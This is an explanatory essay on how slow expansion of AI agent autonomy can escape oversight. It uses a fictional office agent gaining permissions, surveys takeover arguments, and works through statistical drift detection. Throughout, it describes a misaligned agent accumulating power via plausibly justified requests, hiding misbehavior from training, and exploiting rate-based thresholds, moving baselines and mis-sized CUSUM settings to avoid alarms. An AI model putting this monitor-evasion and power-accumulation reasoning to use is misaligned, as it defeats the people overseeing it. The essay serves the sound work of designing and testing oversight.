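# Oversight drift and normalization of deviance as AI autonomy slowly expands

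## What slow expansion of AI autonomy means and why its pace matters

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or editing files. This is roughly the definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use agents that run on its Claude models. A chatbot mainly responds to what a user types. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes an agent as taking a high-level goal from the user, turning it into a plan and carrying out the plan across websites, files and other programs.

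An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person approving each action. People can widen it by dropping an approval step, by granting a new permission (to a folder, say, or a payment system), or by letting the agent run longer with nobody watching. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, order the possibilities by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the far end, observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since even a very capable agent can have to consult its user before every action. (They count an agent's tools under a different heading, "agency". For slow accumulation the wider sense of autonomy is more useful, because a new permission often adds reach and removes an occasion for approval at the same time.)

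Much of the expansion in AI autonomy happens without any large decision. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires users to approve each action by default, but experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. If an untrustworthy system gains autonomy this way, the slow pace might make the problem easier or harder to catch.

### An office agent that gains one permission a week

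Suppose a company installs an agent to help run its office. (The company and the agent are fictional.) On the first day the agent can read the shared calendar and draft emails, which a person then sends. After that it gains one permission a week for two years. Each time there is a written request with a reason, and the office manager approves it. Some entries from the file:

| Week | New permission | Reason on the request |
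|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send meeting invitations without approval | The manager was approving forty a day |
| 9 | Read supplier invoices | Staff kept pasting them in by hand |
| 23 | Add new suppliers to the payment system | Typing in their details took an hour a week |
| 41 | Pay invoices under $500 | Small suppliers complained of late payment |
| 58 | Run overnight with nobody on duty | The month-end report ran past office hours |
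| 76 | Delete old log files | The disk was filling up |
| 97 | Approve access requests from other software | The IT staff had a backlog |

These are all decent reasons, but nobody ever approved the combined power they gave the agent. By the end, it could add a supplier that does not exist, pay it $499 at a time in the middle of the night, and delete the record. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that permissions may each look harmless but together create a risk that reviewing them one by one misses. Parisel also singles out powers like the one from week 97, calling them gatekeeping. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to give someone else access.

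Nothing described so far requires the agent to be misaligned, that is, to pursue aims or use means that the people responsible for it did not intend and would reject. Accumulation, the gradual gain of access, resources or influence, also happens with well-behaved systems and human employees. Security specialists call it privilege creep when it concerns permissions. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) explains that granting a permission is easier than revoking one, so old permissions stay active after people change jobs. It cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker got in through an old test account that had gained elevated privileges over the years.

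*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure the same thing in agents. In a task with three steps, an agent might read a file, change a setting and send a message. If it receives each permission when needed and never gives one back, then at the third step it still holds two permissions it no longer needs. Checking each action separately finds nothing wrong, because the agent has permission for every one. In a small simulated test, Yu and colleagues planted an instruction to send a second email to an outsider after the agent had finished its legitimate sending. The agent sent that email in all nine runs where its permission to send was still active and in none of the three where it had expired. They designed the test to isolate this mechanism, so it shows that leftover permissions can matter but not how often they do.

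If the agent in the office story were misaligned, the written record would look much the same. The agent would initiate some of the 104 requests itself, to serve an aim that nobody gave it, and would offer a plausible reason for each. For example, the disk might have been filling up in week 76 because the agent had been writing large files to it. A reviewer who reads only the requests may be unable to tell the two histories apart, which is a large part of why the subject is hard.

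The worst outcome people worry about is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Misalignment makes this more likely, but experts disagree widely about how likely it is. An office agent with a $500 payment limit is far from that outcome, but it is a useful example because it is easy to keep track of.

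### Thresholds, baselines, levels and rates

An alert threshold is the size of deviation at which a monitor, rule or reviewer raises an alarm. Suppose the company's security software alerts the staff when any account gains more than five permissions in a week. The office agent never gains more than one in a week, so the software sends no alert about it for two years.

That rule is based on the rate, which is how much the agent gains in each period. The level is how much it has accumulated. Here the rate stays at one permission a week while the level climbs from 0 to 104. An alarm on the level would eventually go off, provided somebody had chosen a limit and a baseline to measure from beforehand.

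The agent's permissions can be compared with a baseline, a reference for normal behavior. The company can fix the baseline by writing down what the agent could do on its first day, or it can keep recomputing it from recent experience, for instance as the agent's average holdings over the previous twelve weeks. In week 30 the agent holds 30 added permissions and its twelve-week average is 23.5, a gap of 6.5. In week 100 it holds 100 and the average is 93.5, so the gap is still 6.5. An alarm set to go off at more than ten above the baseline would go off in week 11 if the baseline were fixed and never if it moved. But the fixed-baseline alarm would go off in week 11, and keep going off, even if the agent were entirely trustworthy, and a tired administrator might well reset it to whatever is normal by then.

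Human approvals have a similar gap. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, observe that people who approve an agent's requests rarely consider what the agent already holds or how often it has asked. They propose putting a price on permissions. Extra permissions expire, repeated requests cost more, and the price also rises as the agent approaches a combination that the organization forbids, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world together. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that has already come up in the session. With one of the three parts the price is 1.5 times the base, with two it is 3 times, and the system always refuses the third. Under this kind of scheme, the request to delete logs in week 76 could have met more resistance because of what the agent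 gained in weeks 23 and 41. It is still unclear how well this would work in practice.

In an audit, someone deliberately reviews accumulated records or holdings, whereas an alarm responds to a single event or number as it comes in. In week 60, for example, an accountant might print the list of all sixty added permissions, check which ones the agent still uses, and then consider what somebody could do with all of them together.

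### What can drift

Oversight drift occurs when people gradually check a system less closely, or count fewer things as problems, without deliberately deciding to. The term doesn't imply any particular cause. It is drift if the office manager simply stops opening the attachments, but a policy change (perhaps a bad one) if the company's directors meet in month six, study the agent's record and vote to drop an approval step.

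Normalization of deviance is a more specific process, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal because nothing bad has followed yet. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recounts how she arrived at the idea while studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Suppose the office had a rule that no software pays money without a person's signature. The permission from week 41 is an exception to that rule. After a few months of correct payments, staff cite it as a reason for the next exception, and after a year nobody thinks of it as an exception.

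In discussions of gradual loss of oversight, people can mean changes in quite different things:

- **The system's behavior.** The agent itself starts to act differently. It copies documents into a folder of its own, or asks for permissions that its tasks do not need.
- **The overseers' attention.** In the first month the office manager reads every request, and by month twenty she clicks "approve" between two phone calls. The written rules are the same as before.
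- **The standard they apply.** The manager still reads every word, but she used to ask whether the task needed the permission, and now she asks whether it is any bigger than the last one.

Oversight drift is a change in how closely overseers watch an AI system or in the standard they apply to it. Oversight can decay without any change in the system's behavior, and vice versa.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve prompt after prompt stop looking closely at what they approve. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of permission prompts, which is consistent with fatigue but also with most of the prompts being harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a slower loss of skill, because people who leave the work to an agent get less practice in the judgment needed to oversee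 it. Speed matters too, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). When a system can fix a software flaw in seconds, a human approval step becomes a bottleneck and people remove it. The person goes from approving each action to monitoring a stream of them, and then to reading a summary afterwards.

The standard for what counts as safe can shift even when everyone is paying attention. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens to AI developers, because each generation of systems that companies deploy without catastrophe expands what they implicitly treat as safe for the next. More attentive reviewers would not fix this, and a stricter written rule would not fix the separate problem of a manager who has stopped reading.

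### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Data & Society describes oversight as people supervising agents so that they can recognize failures and address them. People can recognize a failure without addressing it. In month fourteen, a security analyst at the company notices that the agent can both create suppliers and pay them. She files a low-priority ticket, which is still open a year later. By then the finance team relies on the agent to close its books, so taking the permission away would mean hiring someone.

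Whether the company "caught" the problem depends on which part one means. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the recurring damage to the shuttle's seals, and that what mattered was how they defined the risk. One reason knowledge may not lead to action is what she calls structural secrecy: an organization's division of labor can hide the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight, without anyone concealing anything. In the office, the help desk could accurately describe the requests, the finance team the payments, and the analyst the log settings.

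### Two answers about pace

One answer is that a slow pace makes accumulation harder to catch. If someone had requested all 104 permissions at once, the alarm would have gone off and the office manager would have refused. Spread over two years, no single request crosses the alert threshold. The manager compares each request with the last few she approved, which were about the same size, so her sense of what is normal shifts as the agent's permissions grow. By the time somebody adds up the permissions, the office depends on the agent.

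The other answer is that a slow pace makes the accumulation of permissions easier to catch. Over two years of small steps, the company builds up a record of 104 requests and many log entries, and it has time for several audits and some staff turnover. Any of these could lead someone to ask why a calendar assistant can pay suppliers, and a misaligned agent would have to escape detection every time. A sudden grab might be over before anyone has read the alert, while a slow one leaves time to investigate and revoke permissions.

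Both answers are consistent with the idea that slow accumulation leaves a record but tends not to trigger alarms set for single events. They differ on whether anyone will compare that record with an unchanged baseline and act on the result.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Detection statistics can show how soon a monitor with a given threshold and baseline would flag a given rate of gain, assuming somebody responds. Experiments on how well people judge gradual change are relevant to the reviewers themselves. Accident inquiries and audit records come from real organizations where people had years to notice and act, but they are a skewed sample because a slow harm that nobody discovered leaves no case file. The evidence on AI consists of data on how people supervise deployed agents, along with developers' tests and incident records. Tests of AI systems are harder to interpret because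 a model may recognize or suspect that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. If the office agent could tell audit week from an ordinary week, a clean audit would be weak evidence about the agent's behavior during the rest of the year.

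## The arguments for each answer in the debate over AI takeover

Writers on AI takeover, in which AI systems end up controlling the world in place of humans, have argued for both answers about pace. Most of their texts are essays and thought experiments from 2019 to 2025, so they contain premises and mechanisms but very few measurements. They also tend to be about whole economies, a much larger scale than the office agent, though much of the reasoning about detection applies to both.

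### The case that slow accumulation is harder to catch

The best-known version comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In one of its two stories, AI systems pursue whatever people can measure. Trial and error works well for goals that people can check quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and poorly for goals that they can't, such as less crime. As AI does more of the work of companies and governments, the measurable goals take precedence. People notice problems and fix the measures for a while, but eventually the fixing becomes too complicated for human reasoning and they automate that too. Christiano thinks informed people would be unsure whether things were going well. Many people would be getting richer, and the forces taking control away from them would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There might never be a moment when most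 people agree that something has gone wrong.

The other story is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well, and an influence-seeking system would score well too, because doing a good job is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. His argument that overseers would then fail to stop them has roughly four steps:

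1. Early on, the system gains influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless.
2. Overseers can suppress it only while they understand more than it does. After that it can avoid detection, and it might even compromise the monitoring.
3. Because people fix small failures quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would push them into a stronger response.
4. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have little reason to go on behaving well.

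In this story, the accumulation is slow but the open misbehavior at the end is sudden, so an alarm triggered by it would go off too late to help.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power in a coordinated way. A monitor that looks for misbehaving agents might therefore find none. The paper argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labor for over a century. If AI does the work instead, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and strikes and boycotts lose their force at about the same time.

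Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop this, and answer "not necessarily". Their main reason concerns people's ability to act more than their ability to notice. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on shaping policy and public opinion, so the institutions that might have resisted get weaker as the problem grows. Economic growth could also mask the shift, but statistical agencies regularly publish labor's share of income, and a fall from 60% to 20% would be obvious to anyone who compared the figures. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could see that fall and still be unable to reverse it.

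People might also notice that they are losing control and accept it. According to an argument made in online discussions of takeover, each time people give an imperfect AI system some independence, they soon get a large benefit and lose a small amount of control, and the small losses compound. One objection is that if AI systems visibly kept a share of the money or power for themselves, customers would switch to systems that didn't. That depends on whether developers can build such systems at a reasonable cost. If every system on the market keeps a small share, competition slows the loss of control but doesn't stop it.

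Developers' safety work could make warning signs harder to interpret. Karnofsky (2023), in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, imagines two people at an AI company arguing over a chart that shows worrying incidents becoming rarer as the company's models become more capable. One takes this as proof that safety training works. The other suspects that the models have become better at not getting caught. The chart would look the same either way. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who appeared clean during a crackdown on doping because he was unusually good at hiding his own.

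His earlier essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* describes how this could happen. Developers can only penalize the misbehavior they notice. Suppose some AI systems embezzle money and their developers train against every case they find. The systems might learn not to embezzle, or they might learn not to embezzle when they are likely to be caught. Either lesson would reduce the number of known cases. Karnofsky expects warning signs, even some failed takeover attempts, but he worries that they will be ambiguous and that they will become less frequent because the systems have learned to avoid getting caught.

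### The case that slow accumulation is easier to catch

An AI system that meant to take over the world would have no past success to learn from and would have trouble practicing. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* (2023), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, is about early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Bayesian Investor expects such systems to do well at tasks where experience gives them decent feedback, such as manipulating public opinion, and worse at tasks like fighting a war, which require a grasp of cause and effect that is hard to test in advance. Such a system could easily overestimate its chances and attempt a takeover too early.

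titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, makes a similar case with a simulation. (Leeroy Jenkins is a video game player who famously charged into battle before his team was ready.) A plan for takeover depends on many facts that a system could learn only by extensive experiment, and experiments risk exposure. In the simulation, 1,000 misaligned systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The first attack comes from the system with the lowest estimate, typically a little under four years in, and so it is badly unprepared. People then know that they have a problem. titotal presents the numbers as an illustration only, and grants that the argument fails if a system can go from harmless to world-destroying very fast. The hope of an early warning therefore depends on a fairly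 slow pace.

The simulation's result also depends on how different the systems are. It draws each system's estimate separately, but a thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same estimate, so they might behave more like a handful of systems. When titotal reruns the simulation with ten systems, the first attack typically comes after about seven and a half years. With three, the first attacker has a decent chance of being ready.

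Waiting is risky for a misaligned system too. Its developers may replace it, or retrain it in a way that changes its aims. Someone may discover what it is doing, or a rival system may act first. The higher these risks are, the more reason it has to act early, even with a poor chance of success, because it may have no chance later. It has less reason to act early if it expects its successor to have similar aims, or if it can influence its own retraining.

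The argument from rehearsal is much weaker for the slow accumulation of permissions than for steps that a well-behaved system would never take, such as secretly copying itself to an outside server. The office agent doesn't need a rehearsal, because it can ask for a permission and see whether the manager grants it. A refusal sets it back very little, and the record of the request looks like every other request in the file.

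### What a misaligned system risks with each step

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, analyzes these incentives by comparing an AI system's best "rogue" option, its best plan for gaining power in ways that people did not intend, with its best alternative. His example is an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live on the run. If she fails, she may go to prison. If she doesn't try, she can keep her job, which she may like.

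Carlsmith describes the factors in words. One simple way to combine them is to say that going rogue is worth it when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is the chance of success, A is the value of what the system would gain ("ambition"), I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way ("inhibition"), F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of carrying on as normal.

Suppose that S and I are zero for the office agent. In this example, which uses invented numbers, grabbing every permission at once would be worth 100 to the agent and has a 50% chance of success. Failure would be worth −200, because the company would shut the agent down. The attempt is therefore worth 50 − 100 = −50, so the agent doesn't make it. A single small step is worth 1 and has a 99% chance of success. If the only penalty is a refused request, the step is worth about 0.99, and the agent takes it.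 But if one suspicious step would also lead to a shutdown, the step is worth 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, and the agent doesn't take it. So even a monitor that catches only 1% of steps could deter slow accumulation, provided that the company reacts strongly to what it catches. But well-behaved agents make odd requests too, and a company that shut down an agent for each one would soon shut down all its agents, including the well-behaved ones.

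In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith points out that classic arguments for expecting takeover assume a system so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed. Such a system would have little reason to consider failure. A system that is still gaining permissions is presumably weaker and has more to lose, but the risk of being caught deters it less as it gains the means to survive discovery.

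Carlsmith also says that this applies only if a system cares about outcomes far enough ahead for the plan to work, and sticks to the plan. Many of the tasks people want from AI are short, and he doubts that they would encourage a system to gather resources on a large scale. A deliberate two-year campaign for permissions therefore takes unusual patience, which isn't needed for the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

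### Three hundred chances to catch it

A simple calculation illustrates the argument that a long record gives overseers more chances to catch drift. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of catching each step, its chance of catching at least one of n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 65% for the 104 permissions in the office and about 95% for 300 steps.

Independence means that missing one step tells you nothing about whether the monitor will miss the next. Now suppose there is an even chance that the monitor is blind to this kind of step altogether, perhaps because it has no access to the relevant log. If it isn't blind, it catches each step with a 1% chance as before. All the figures fall by half:

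| Steps | Chance of catching at least one, if independent | Chance if the monitor may be blind |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | 25% |
| 104 | 65% | 32% |
| 300 | 95% | 48% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | just under 50% |

No number of further steps lifts the last column above 50%.

This also changes how much evidence a clean record provides. Suppose that the company initially puts the chance that its agent is misaligned at 10%, and that a misaligned agent would have taken 300 improper steps by now. The monitor, which we assume never raises false alarms, has reported nothing. If the steps are independent, the company can lower its estimate to about 0.5%. If the monitor may be blind, the estimate should only fall to about 5.5%, and even an endless clean record would leave it above 5%.

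The disagreement is largely about which column is closer to the truth, and there are good reasons to doubt independence. The same software and the same manager review every step, so they will probably overlook again whatever they overlooked once. The system may also learn from what gets through. Karnofsky considers a developer who sends every hundredth answer to a panel for extra review and penalizes any problems the panel finds. He argues that this trains a capable enough system to give answers that look good to the panel. Simply switching off the systems that fail has a similar effect, because the ones that evade detection stay in use.

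A second monitor helps more than a longer record if it is different enough from the first. If the company has two monitors, each with an independent 50% chance of being blind to a problem, the maximum chance of detecting that problem rises from 50% to 75%. An outside accountant who starts from bank statements might be different enough, but a new office manager who learns the job from the old one probably isn't.

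The 1% figure also depends on an assumption about step size, because larger steps are presumably easier to catch. If an agent takes 30 steps and the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each, the overall chance of detection is about 96%. Suppose the agent instead splits the same gain into 300 steps, each a tenth as large. If the chance of catching each step also falls to a tenth, to 1%, the overall chance hardly changes, but if it falls to a hundredth, to 0.1%, the overall chance drops to about 26%. Slow accumulation therefore helps the agent avoid detection when small steps are disproportionately hard to see, as they are under a fixed alert threshold. A monitor that added up small deviations could reduce that advantage.

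### Whether small steps are informative

Overseers can learn about a system's alignment from a small, reversible increase in its autonomy only to the extent that a well-behaved system and a misaligned one would use that autonomy differently. Supporters of gradual expansion often assume that every such step teaches overseers something about the system. But if both systems would pay small invoices correctly for a year, a year of correct payments doesn't distinguish between them, though it may be good evidence that the agent can process invoices.

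Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI people can safely test is in a different situation from the AI that matters, because only the latter has a realistic option of killing everyone. Carlsmith describes a similar problem in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. People need AI systems to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but they can't safely offer such an option to see what happens.

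This seems right about the most dangerous options, but less so about the smaller steps that lead to them. A clumsy or impatient system may misuse a small permission, and the company then learns something with little harm done. Small steps also let the company test its own monitoring. It could slip a plainly unreasonable request into the manager's queue once a month and count how many she approves. That would help show whether she is blind to such requests, which the calculation above depends on. It could also withdraw a permission for a week to find out whether the office still works without it.

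### Whether noticing leads to action

titotal expects people to react strongly if an AI system deliberately kills someone. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of airport security measures, and the Chernobyl accident set back nuclear power for a long time. But both were sudden and unmistakable. They tell us little about how people would respond to a report that an agent has gained its sixtieth permission.

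Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event works as a warning only if it gives people information they already know would confirm the danger, presents it in a form they recognize quickly, and points to a suitable next action. A slow accumulation of AI autonomy is less likely to meet the first two conditions, since there may be no event at all. It could better meet the third, because revoking a permission is an obvious and easy response, at least early on.

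Even a clear disaster might teach people the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, also from the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an AI system clumsy enough to cause a disaster and then lose would almost certainly be much weaker than the systems they fear most. People could then blame the disaster on that system's stupidity. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that no meaningful warnings would come before a catastrophe, and the post argues that this now looks less likely. It recommends preparing for warnings, especially ambiguous ones.

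A slow pace leaves time for such preparation. In the first month, the office could have written a rule that no software may both create suppliers and pay them, and named the person who must revoke the permission if any software did both. In month fourteen, the security analyst could then have applied that rule instead of only filing a ticket.

### The reply that a slow path leads to the same endpoint

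Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the pace of AI development matters much in the end. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, they say they predict the endpoint, not the path to it. AI might become truly dangerous in six months, or the field might stall for six years and then need another six. Either way, they argue, AI will keep improving faster than humans can improve themselves, so AI systems will gain more and more power. Once some group of those systems could take the planet's resources for itself, the outcome depends on whether any of them deeply cares about people.

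People who make this reply accept that a slow path might be full of warnings. Their argument holds only if nobody uses the extra time to stop development, or to learn how to build AI systems that can be trusted with that much power. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems short of superintelligence might do useful work on the second task. Christiano's position is in between. He thinks the dangers are worse when progress is fast, but he is still scared even if there are several years to prepare.

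The outcome is much less fixed for a single company with a single agent. The company can take back the agent's permissions for as long as it can still pay its suppliers and close its books without the agent.

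## What statistics says about detecting slow change

Factories have long had to deal with slow change. As a cutting tool wears down, for example, the parts it makes get slightly wider every week. For about a century, statisticians have studied when an inspector with noisy measurements should conclude that something has changed. Their results apply to any number an overseer can record regularly, such as how many files an AI agent opens in a day or how much money it handles.

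If a monitor has the same small chance of catching each step, a longer series of steps gives it more chances. A monitor with a memory can do better, because it can add up evidence that is too weak to justify an alarm on its own. The effect of a slow pace then depends on what the monitor measures and what it compares the measurements with. If it measures the rate of gain, a system that gains ten times more slowly can have gained ten times as much by the time the alarm goes off. If it compares the level with a fixed baseline, the slower system will have gained only about half as much as the faster one when the alarm goes off.

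### Single readings and running totals

The Shewhart chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s, compares each new reading with a limit and ignores all earlier readings. Engineers often set the limit at three standard deviations from the normal value, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the random noise. Noise alone then sets off the alarm about once in 370 readings. According to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), no method with the same false-alarm rate has a better chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. But Shewhart charts are slow to detect small changes. In an example from *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022), a chart with one false alarm per 500 readings takes 202 readings on average to react to a shift of half a standard deviation.

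The statistician E. S. Page published an alternative in 1954, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that he wanted a method that was easy to use and worked well, and wasn't trying to prove that it was the best possible one. Someone who expects a shift of size d, measured in standard deviations, does the following:

1. Measure the new reading from the normal value and subtract d/2.
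2. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when d times the total reaches a threshold b.

Before the shift, the readings average zero and the subtraction keeps pulling the total back down. After the shift they average d, so the total grows by about d/2 per reading. In this invented example d is 1, b is 6.9, and the shift happens after the second reading:

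| Reading | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

No single reading reaches 3, so a Shewhart chart wouldn't react. The running total passes 6.9 at the eighth reading after the shift.

A threshold b of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, is reached when some run of recent readings is 1,000 times as likely with the shift as without it. Each reading after the shift adds d²/2 to the evidence on average, so detection takes about 2b/d² readings. If the shift d is half as large, detection takes four times as long.

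In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) studied how quickly a rule can detect a change while keeping false alarms rare. As Xie and colleagues explain, he showed that CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare.

Xie and colleagues also give an example in which the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. A plot of the readings looks the same before and after the shift. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it 60 readings later, which is lucky, because the average delay at that threshold would be a few hundred readings. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but it would also have given a false alarm at reading 112.

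Using past readings helps a control chart most when the change is small. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) compares a Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest reading, with a chart that plots an average of past readings, weighted toward recent ones. For upward shifts of 1% to 5%, the averaging chart reduced the average detection delay by about 15–40% in many cases. For shifts of 10% or more, both charts detected the change within one or two inspections.

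### The rate and the level

Suppose a monitor takes one reading per period, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1, and knows how fast a drift it is looking for. It raises the alarm at b = ln 1000, or about 6.9. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) prove that false alarms are then at least 1,000 periods apart on average. (For small drifts they are much rarer than that. In the first example below, the average is around 200,000 periods.)

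First, suppose the monitor watches the rate. The agent's gains normally vary around zero, then start to average d. Detection takes about 2b/d² periods, by which time the agent has gained about 2b/d units. If d is 0.1, detection takes about 1,380 periods and the agent gains about 138 units. A Shewhart chart with equally rare false alarms would take well over 100,000 periods to detect the same shift. If d is 0.01, detection takes about 138,000 periods, or nearly 380 years of daily readings, and the agent gains about 1,380 units.

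Now suppose the monitor instead compares the level, the agent's total holdings, with a baseline fixed at the start. After n periods the true level is dn, so later readings contribute more evidence. The reading in period i contributes (di)²/2 on average, which adds up to about d²n³/6 over n periods. The evidence therefore reaches b after about (6b/d²)^(1/3) periods, when the level is about (6bd)^(1/3). This follows from a theorem by Liang and colleagues for changes that keep growing. Their example is exponential growth, as in the early phase of a new pandemic wave.

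| Gain per period | Watching the rate: periods | Units gained | Watching the level: periods | Units gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 138 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 1,380 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 million | 13,800 | 346 | 0.35 |

So a slower agent accumulates more before it is detected if the monitor watches the rate, and less if the monitor watches the level, though it stays undetected for longer in both cases. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) reports a similar delay in a different monitoring problem, where gradual changes took longer to detect than abrupt ones of the same size because the evidence built up gradually. But for accumulation, the amount the agent holds when the alarm goes off matters more than the time detection took.

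If an agent gains a total of G units evenly over n periods, monitoring the rate yields evidence of about G²/(2n), and monitoring the level yields about G²n/6. The alarm threshold is 6.9. For ten units over 100 periods, the evidence is 0.5 from the rate and about 1,700 from the level. Over 1,000 periods, it is 0.05 and about 17,000. Against a level monitor, a misaligned agent would do better to wait and then take everything at once. A Shewhart chart of the rate is good at catching such a jump, so an overseer would want to monitor both the rate and the level.

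The two monitors differ this much because their noise comes from different sources. In the level example, the noise is measurement error, and each reading has a new error. In the rate example, the agent actually gains a bit more in some periods and a bit less in others, and those differences stay in its total. After 1,380 periods they would typically have moved the total about 37 units up or down, so a drift that had added only 40 units could easily be mistaken for chance. Recording the total wouldn't help, because it contains the same random gains. The level monitor therefore has its advantage only if normal holdings stay constant or change in a way the overseer can predict.

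The level of the office agent's permissions is easy to measure. Anyone can print the list and see, without a statistical test, that 60 permissions have been added. Noise is more of a problem when measuring resources and influence, such as how often staff follow the agent's recommendations about spending.

Monitoring the level also works better than monitoring the rate when the overseer has assumed the wrong size of drift. A CUSUM designed to detect a shift of 1 subtracts 0.5 from every reading. If it is applied to the rate, and the agent's average gain per period rises by only 0.1, the running total tends to shrink by 0.4 per period and the alarm goes off only by chance. An agent that knew this setting could keep its average gain below 0.5 indefinitely. If the same test is applied to the level, an agent that gains 0.01 per period passes 0.5 after 50 periods, and the alarm goes off roughly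 37 periods after that, which is only a little later than with the ideal test.

(Page's original method assumes that the change is a jump that then stays the same size. Statisticians have also looked at steady drifts, for instance in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), which compares several types of chart. Liang and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that tries a whole range of possible drifts, so the overseer doesn't have to know the size in advance.)

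Detecting slow change requires keeping old data. The test that Liang and colleagues analyze uses a limited window of past data, which must be at least as long as the expected delay. With daily readings, a company that deletes its logs after 90 days could still run the level test for a drift of 0.01, but not the rate test, which needs almost four years of logs even for a drift of 0.1.

### A baseline that moves

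The level monitor loses most of its advantage if its baseline follows the agent, as the twelve-week average did in the office. Suppose the monitor compares each reading with the average of the previous 30 and raises an alarm when the gap reaches 3 units. If the level rises by 0.01 per period, the average reflects the level about 15.5 periods ago, so the gap is 0.155. After 1,000 periods the level has passed 10, but the gap from drift is still 0.155, far below the limit. Noise pushes a reading over the limit about once in 390 periods, compared with once in 630 without drift, but anyone investigating such an alarm would probably dismiss it as a fluke.

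The drift still shows in the data, because the gap averages 0.155 when it would average zero if nothing were changing. A CUSUM of the gaps would detect the drift after very roughly 575 periods, when the level is a little under 6. With a fixed baseline, the monitor would have detected it at a level of 0.75.

Companies do use moving baselines. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe *MOSS*, a system that monitors product recommendations at the retailer Target. Every four hours, an AI model scores a sample of recommendations from 1 to 10. The system compares the latest scores with a seven-day average to catch sudden drops. It also compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average to catch slow declines, and issues a warning if the gap reaches one point. If scores fell steadily by 0.02 points a day, the two averages would differ by about 0.23 points, so neither check would issue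 a warning, even though scores would be two points lower after 100 days. A parallel check on the share of low scores could miss the decline in the same way. Reviewers would still see more alerts about individual bad recommendations and might notice the decline from those. Nesen and colleagues say that they chose the limits by judgment and have yet to test how quickly the checks detect drift.

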